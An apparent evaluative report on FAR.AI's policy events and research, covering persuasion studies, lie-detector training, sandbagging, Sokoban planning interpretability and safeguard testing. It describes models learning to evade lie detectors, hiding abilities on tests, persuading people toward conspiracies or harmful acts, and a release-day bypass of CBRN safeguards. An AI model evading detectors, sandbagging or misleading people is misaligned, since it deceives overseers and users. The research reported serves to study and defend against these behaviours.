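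Official standards would help, but Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab said the European bodies responsible for them had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) summarizes these talks. FAR.AI plans to hold an edition of the conference in Brussels in February 2027.

### Evidence of influence

FAR.AI's press release on the first conference described it as "a vital bridge" between research and policy. The progress of the two bills is not evidence for that claim. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), two weeks before the conference began, and Bores had already written the bill he presented.

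Later events explain the chip bill's progress better. The Super Micro indictment came before the committee vote. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the renewed interest that autumn to a scandal surrounding Huang. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Bill Huizenga, a Republican supporter of the bill, credited technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry.

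The conference could still have been useful in ways that would not appear in voting records. Congressional staff may have learned how a ping test works, or met an engineer they later called for advice. Outsiders cannot check this, partly because of the event's rules. FAR.AI published 27 talks but kept the attendee list private, so it is unclear how many of the 150 attendees worked in government.

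FAR.AI could give some evidence without naming anyone by publishing how many attendees came from Congress, federal agencies and state governments, or how many asked speakers for help afterwards.

### Events with partners

FAR.AI's role in its other policy events ranged from joint host to legal home for somebody else's project.

| Event | Date | Size | FAR.AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIAP, Washington | 31 May–1 June 2025 | Over 150 | Led, with three partners |
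| TIAP, Washington | 30–31 March 2026 | Over 200 | Led, with the same partners |
| Paris AI Security Forum | 9 February 2025 | About 200 | Co-ran; staff handled operations |
| AI Safety Connect, UN General Assembly | September 2025 | Over 100 | Gleave moderated a panel; wider role unclear |
| Journalism workshop, Washington | 17 November 2025 | Not published | Co-hosted |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Three meetings, 2023–2024 | Not published by FAR.AI | Housed the organizer |

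The Paris AI Security Forum took place the day before an international AI summit in the city. Security specialists, engineers and policymakers discussed how to stop people from stealing models, hijacking AI agents or using AI for cyberattacks. In one talk, Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University explained how his team had made AI-controlled robots block emergency exits and carry out covert surveillance, according to *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025).

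In its newsletter *FAR.AI 2025 Q1* (2025), FAR.AI listed the forum among the events its team had organized. The AI Security Forum's page describes a smaller role for FAR.AI, naming Nitarshan Rajkumar, Jacob Lagerros and Caleb Parikh as the organizers and crediting Vael Gates and Lindsay Murachver of FAR.AI with operational support. It also says that FAR.AI ran the event jointly with the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a grantmaker.

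FAR.AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism hosted the half-day journalism workshop, which was for reporters only. The aim was to improve coverage of advanced AI by giving reporters background knowledge and contacts. Toner and Bores spoke there too, along with Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The workshop could affect policy indirectly, since legislators read the news, but FAR.AI has not pointed to any resulting article.

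FAR.AI's part in AI Safety Connect is less clear. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes the event as "co-organised with" the think tank The Future Society and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, but mentions only one specific contribution, Gleave's panel. The panel included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Keze Zhou of UCloud, a Chinese cloud company. Gleave concluded that AI companies worldwide need shared technical standards against misuse.

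### The Safe AI Forum and talks with Chinese scientists

FAR.AI had already supported a more ambitious attempt to bring the two countries together, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). FAR.AI was the fiscal sponsor of the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the dialogues. Scientists from China and the West attend without representing their governments and usually sign a joint statement at the end. The first three meetings took place in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024 and Venice in September 2024.

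The Beijing statement set out five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. It also should not be able to mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

In Venice the participants moved from limits on AI systems to the institutions that could enforce them. Their statement called AI safety a global public good and made three requests:

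- **Emergency preparedness.** Governments should agree on how to prepare for advanced AI and set up an international body of national safety authorities. Each country would adopt at least a few basic measures, such as registering models and setting "tripwires", or warning signs that call for action.
- **Safety assurance.** Developers should show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. Above certain levels of capability, governments could demand a detailed safety case before release.
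- **Independent research.** New global funds should pay for research on safety and on verification, so that governments could check developers' claims and perhaps, later, each other's.

The Safe AI Forum became an independent organization in early 2025. Gleave joined its board and Karl Berzins, FAR.AI's other founder, stayed on as an adviser, so the two organizations remain close. FAR.AI deserves credit for giving the project a legal home while it was small, but the forum's team organized the meetings and the participants wrote the statements.

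Supporters of unofficial diplomacy often cite the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957 onward to discuss nuclear weapons. Scientists can keep talking when their governments are on bad terms, and they can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. If the governments later negotiate, some of the technical groundwork is already done and they know people on the other side. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, although historians still disagree about how much it contributed to particular treaties.

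One argument against the dialogues is that the participants cannot commit their governments to anything. Those who accept an invitation probably worry about AI more than their colleagues do, so agreement among them may be weak evidence of what either country would accept. Chinese scientists also have less freedom to criticize their government, which makes it hard to know whether a joint statement reflects what they believe or what they are allowed to say. American critics might add that a rival could learn about the security of US systems from research on verification.

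The dialogues seem worth their modest cost, but mainly as preparation. Two of the three Venice requests depend on governments, and FAR.AI's newsletters about the meetings do not mention any government that has adopted either. Scientists can begin the third, research on verification, without a treaty.

It also overlaps with the work FAR.AI promotes in Washington. Signed reports from a chip could one day help two countries check that both are keeping an agreement. The Chip Security Act would use them to keep American chips out of China. Beijing has already denounced that bill and the two others in the defense package, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Chinese officials may find the technology harder to trust in a treaty if they first encounter it in an export ban.

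## Research beyond robustness

In 2024 FAR.AI still worked mostly on robustness. It released 12 papers that year. Three of the four highlights in its first newsletter, *AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), were about attacks on AI systems or defenses against them, and the fourth was about how a neural network plans. By the end of 2025 FAR.AI had also studied persuasion and honesty, and it was testing the safeguards of the largest AI companies' newest models.

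### Persuasion

Earlier experiments had shown that a conversation with a chatbot can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can strengthen such beliefs just as easily. Costello works at Carnegie Mellon University, and four of his eight co-authors work at FAR.AI.

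American adults each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory, and afterwards asked them to rate their belief again. The first three experiments used different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against |
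|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive when arguing for the theory as when arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

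The instruction to be accurate reduced the harmful effect by about two-thirds and barely changed the helpful one. In 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which a claim-by-claim fact-check may not catch.

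In the first experiment, arguing against a theory shifted the beliefs of 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favor. The researchers then corrected the false claims in a second conversation with the misled participants, whose belief fell to almost six points below where it had started. Because the correction came immediately, the study couldn't measure how long the false belief would otherwise have lasted. It also provides little evidence about committed skeptics, since every participant started out undecided.

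In *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI called it striking that trust in AI rose more after the misleading conversations. That difference was only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and it was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Even when told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. This is good evidence that developers can build such a safeguard into a capable model, and that most had not. Participants also drafted social media posts, and arguing against a theory changed what they were willing to share much more than arguing for it did.

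FAR.AI's other main persuasion project, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, measures whether a model will *try* to persuade someone of something harmful. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) uses 600 topics, written with the help of AI, that range from harmless opinions to serious crimes. The model under test talks for three rounds with a second model, which plays a user who disagrees. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

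The test avoids exposing real people to dangerous arguments, but it can't show whether the arguments would work. The judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time overall and 77% on the most harmful topics. It was poor at grading how hard a model was trying, so the test only records whether the model tried.

The test exposed a gap in GPT-4o's safeguards. The model refused every time Kowal and colleagues asked for direct help with 100 seriously harmful acts, but when they told it to persuade someone else to commit such acts, it tried in 59 of 100 cases.

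FAR.AI shared its results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the latest version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme acts at a rate more than 50 percentage points lower than earlier versions did. FAR.AI said its disclosure prompted fixes at Google and OpenAI.

The improvement at Google did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request on the most harmful topics, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%. Gemini's rate had gone up and down with each release over the previous year, so the drop after FAR.AI's disclosure may have been due to a fix that Google failed to carry over, or partly a coincidence. Gemini 3 Pro's rate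 also varied with its reasoning setting, from about 90% on low to 25% on high.

A model that scores low on extreme topics can still spread falsehoods. Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control, and Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the relevant conversations in Costello's fourth experiment.

### Training with lie detectors

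Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better. People sometimes prefer a pleasant lie because they don't realize it's false, so this training can teach a model to deceive. A lie detector, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, could alert the people comparing answers. But the model might learn to fool the detector.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) presented *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* at NeurIPS. They studied which conditions lead to honesty and which lead to evasion. Their data consisted of about 65,000 AI-written exchanges, each with an honest and a deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies any incident.

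The experiment had four steps:

1. Cundy and Gleave trained a detector on 5% of the examples, using correct labels.
2. They ran it on the rest and gave each answer a score: 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught.
3. They simulated people choosing between the two answers. The probability of choosing a lie with score *L* over a truth with score *T* was e^L / (e^L + e^T). This gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one, although the paper puts the second figure at 5%.
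4. They trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these choices and counted how often it lied in response to new questions.

Lying therefore still paid off whenever the detector missed it. What the model learned depended mainly on three things.

Under a training method called GRPO, training with a detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied 8% of the time. When the detector caught only 57%, the model lied 93% of the time. The lying rate changed abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70–75%.

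In GRPO, the model writes its own answers during training and learns which ones score well, so it can discover lies that escape detection. DPO, a simpler method, uses only fixed pairs of answers. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

GRPO includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behavior, which developers normally use to keep its answers coherent. The penalty also affected honesty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time.

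Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted. Their results come from one dataset, simulated people and small models whose developers had already trained them to be honest. The strong penalty may also be impractical for the largest models, since newer training methods tend to weaken it. In June 2026 FAR.AI partly addressed the concern about model size, reporting that undetected lying fell as models grew, as long as the detector's training data covered the kind of material used in later training.

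FAR.AI also studied "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Retraining a suspect model to answer correctly was the most promising method, but FAR.AI concluded that the field still needed more reliable methods.

### How a small network plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make a level impossible to finish. FAR.AI copied an existing network design and trained the network to play by trial and error. Other researchers had already suspected that networks with this design could plan, because they solved more levels when given extra time.

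Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested this in two ways in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They first trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to read the network's internal activity. The probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Because a network can contain information without using it, they also edited the activity to change the plan. This redirected a box as intended 49% of the time, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any that worked.

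The network also sometimes "paced", moving in circles before making a push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times, which suggests that it had learned to pace to gain time for planning.

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of the mechanism. The network's memory contains 96 grids that correspond to the board, and 59 of them store planned moves. A high value on a square means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction.

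The network builds a route from both ends, forward from the box and backward from the target. If a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another. When there are two possible routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one prevails. In 2024 the researchers had found no mechanism for choosing between alternative plans, though they said they had low confidence in that result.

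To check their account, the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 planning grids had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 grids. After they strengthened the connections that extend routes, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

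The work matters for alignment because a system that plans internally could pursue goals other than those its developers trained it on. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a real, harmless example of this. Training penalized every step, but the network's internal ranking of routes does not include their length. The network tends to take short routes only because they connect first.

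Gleave (2025), in *Building Bridges*, called this the first mechanistic explanation of a network that had learned to plan. The explanation is partial, since the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 grids. The network is also tiny, with 1.29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The language model in the lie-detector study has about 6,000 times as many, so inspecting each of its parts by hand would be hard.

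### Testing companies' safeguards

Most of FAR.AI's safeguard testing in 2025 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with extra protections to keep it from helping people make such weapons. On the day of the release, FAR.AI's Ian McKenzie got past those protections and obtained information about chemical weapons that they should have blocked. FAR.AI reported the weakness to Anthropic and discussed how to fix it.

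FAR.AI worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 before its release. It found the model's CBRN safeguards stronger than those on earlier OpenAI models, but still bypassed all the real-time ones. OpenAI addressed that weakness before the release, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. In the same newsletter, FAR.AI wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to reduce the risks, but it did not name a specific fix.

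The GPT-5 case is probably the best example of FAR.AI's research having a direct effect. It shows the value of access before release, because developers can fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. However, the account comes from FAR.AI, and outsiders can't tell how serious the remaining weaknesses were.

Early access also creates a conflict of interest. The company decides whom to invite back, so a tester has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. FAR.AI's cap on revenue from AI developers doesn't cover the value of access. Keeping a weakness secret until the company has fixed it protects the public from copycats and the company from criticism.

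FAR.AI's record is somewhat reassuring. It published the poor Gemini 3 Pro results even though Google supports a fund that gives FAR.AI money. In July 2026 it compared four models' safeguards under the same conditions and reported that those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each failed at a cost of under $300. The two models whose safeguards held, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the companies whose safeguards FAR.AI had helped to test in 2025. That help may have made the safeguards stronger, but outside testers would need to repeat the comparison to rule out the possibility that FAR.AI tested those two models more gently.

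### The European Commission contract

FAR.AI now also tests models for a regulator. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. The Commission invited bids for technical help in a notice titled *Belgija*, published on a Lithuanian procurement site. Under the articles cited in the notice, the office can monitor developers, evaluate their models and ask them to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

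The Commission divided the work into six contracts. FAR.AI leads the group that won the contract on CBRN risks. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modeling and governance. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) also lists three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the harmful manipulation contract, where its persuasion research should be useful.

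The CBRN group has four main tasks:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how AI could contribute to an attack and at what point the risk becomes unacceptable
- assemble existing tests, develop new ones and set a standard format for reporting results
- attack models to find weaknesses, and study how much they would help someone trying to cause harm
- brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards

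SecureBio (2026) will adapt its existing Virology Capabilities Test, write new biological tests and compare AI systems' scores with those of human experts.

The six contracts were worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, put the CBRN part at €1.8 million. Over three years, that is €600,000 a year split among six organizations, so FAR.AI's share would be small next to the $8.6 million it spent in 2024. The contract matters more for the influence it offers than for the money, because the AI Office could act on the group's findings.

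FAR.AI and SecureBio announced the award in February 2026. No finished risk model or test from the contract appears to be public yet. Even successful work may remain unpublished, because the Commission wants the new tests for its own private use. Keeping them private makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging the work.

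This work also raises a question of independence, because FAR.AI will help a regulator assess companies that it also advises on safeguards. Those companies support the AI Safety Fund, which helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. There is no sign that the companies influenced the test's questions. The Commission could reduce the risk by having a group with no such ties check a sample of the results.

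### Many projects, few researchers

At the end of 2025, FAR.AI had researchers working on robustness, safeguard testing, persuasion, honesty and interpretability. It was still planning a technical governance division and a fellowship. The division would develop ways to verify companies' safety claims and work with governments on standards. The fellowship would offer paid research posts of three to six months that could lead to permanent jobs, and FAR.AI hoped to support more than 20 fellows a year.

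FAR.AI expected to launch the fellowship in late January 2026 but does not appear to have announced any fellows or the opening of the governance division. Its July 2026 staff list included one policy researcher, so some governance work may have begun without a separate team.

The case for this breadth is that nobody knows which approach to safety will succeed. Work on one project also helps others. Costello's first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards FAR.AI had removed with a technique from its robustness research. The lie detectors, like the Sokoban probes, read a model's internal activity.

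Covering these five areas left FAR.AI with few people for each. It had about 15 researchers, or three per area on average. Only two people wrote the lie-detector paper, and Gleave, who also runs the organization, is an author of all five papers on persuasion, honesty and Sokoban. More staff could have tested the lie detectors on a second dataset or worked through more of the Sokoban network.

On balance, the portfolio has worked reasonably well because FAR.AI followed up its persuasion and honesty results. The governance division is harder to justify at the current size, because verifying companies' claims would draw on the people who test safeguards, and they already have a three-year commitment to the Commission.
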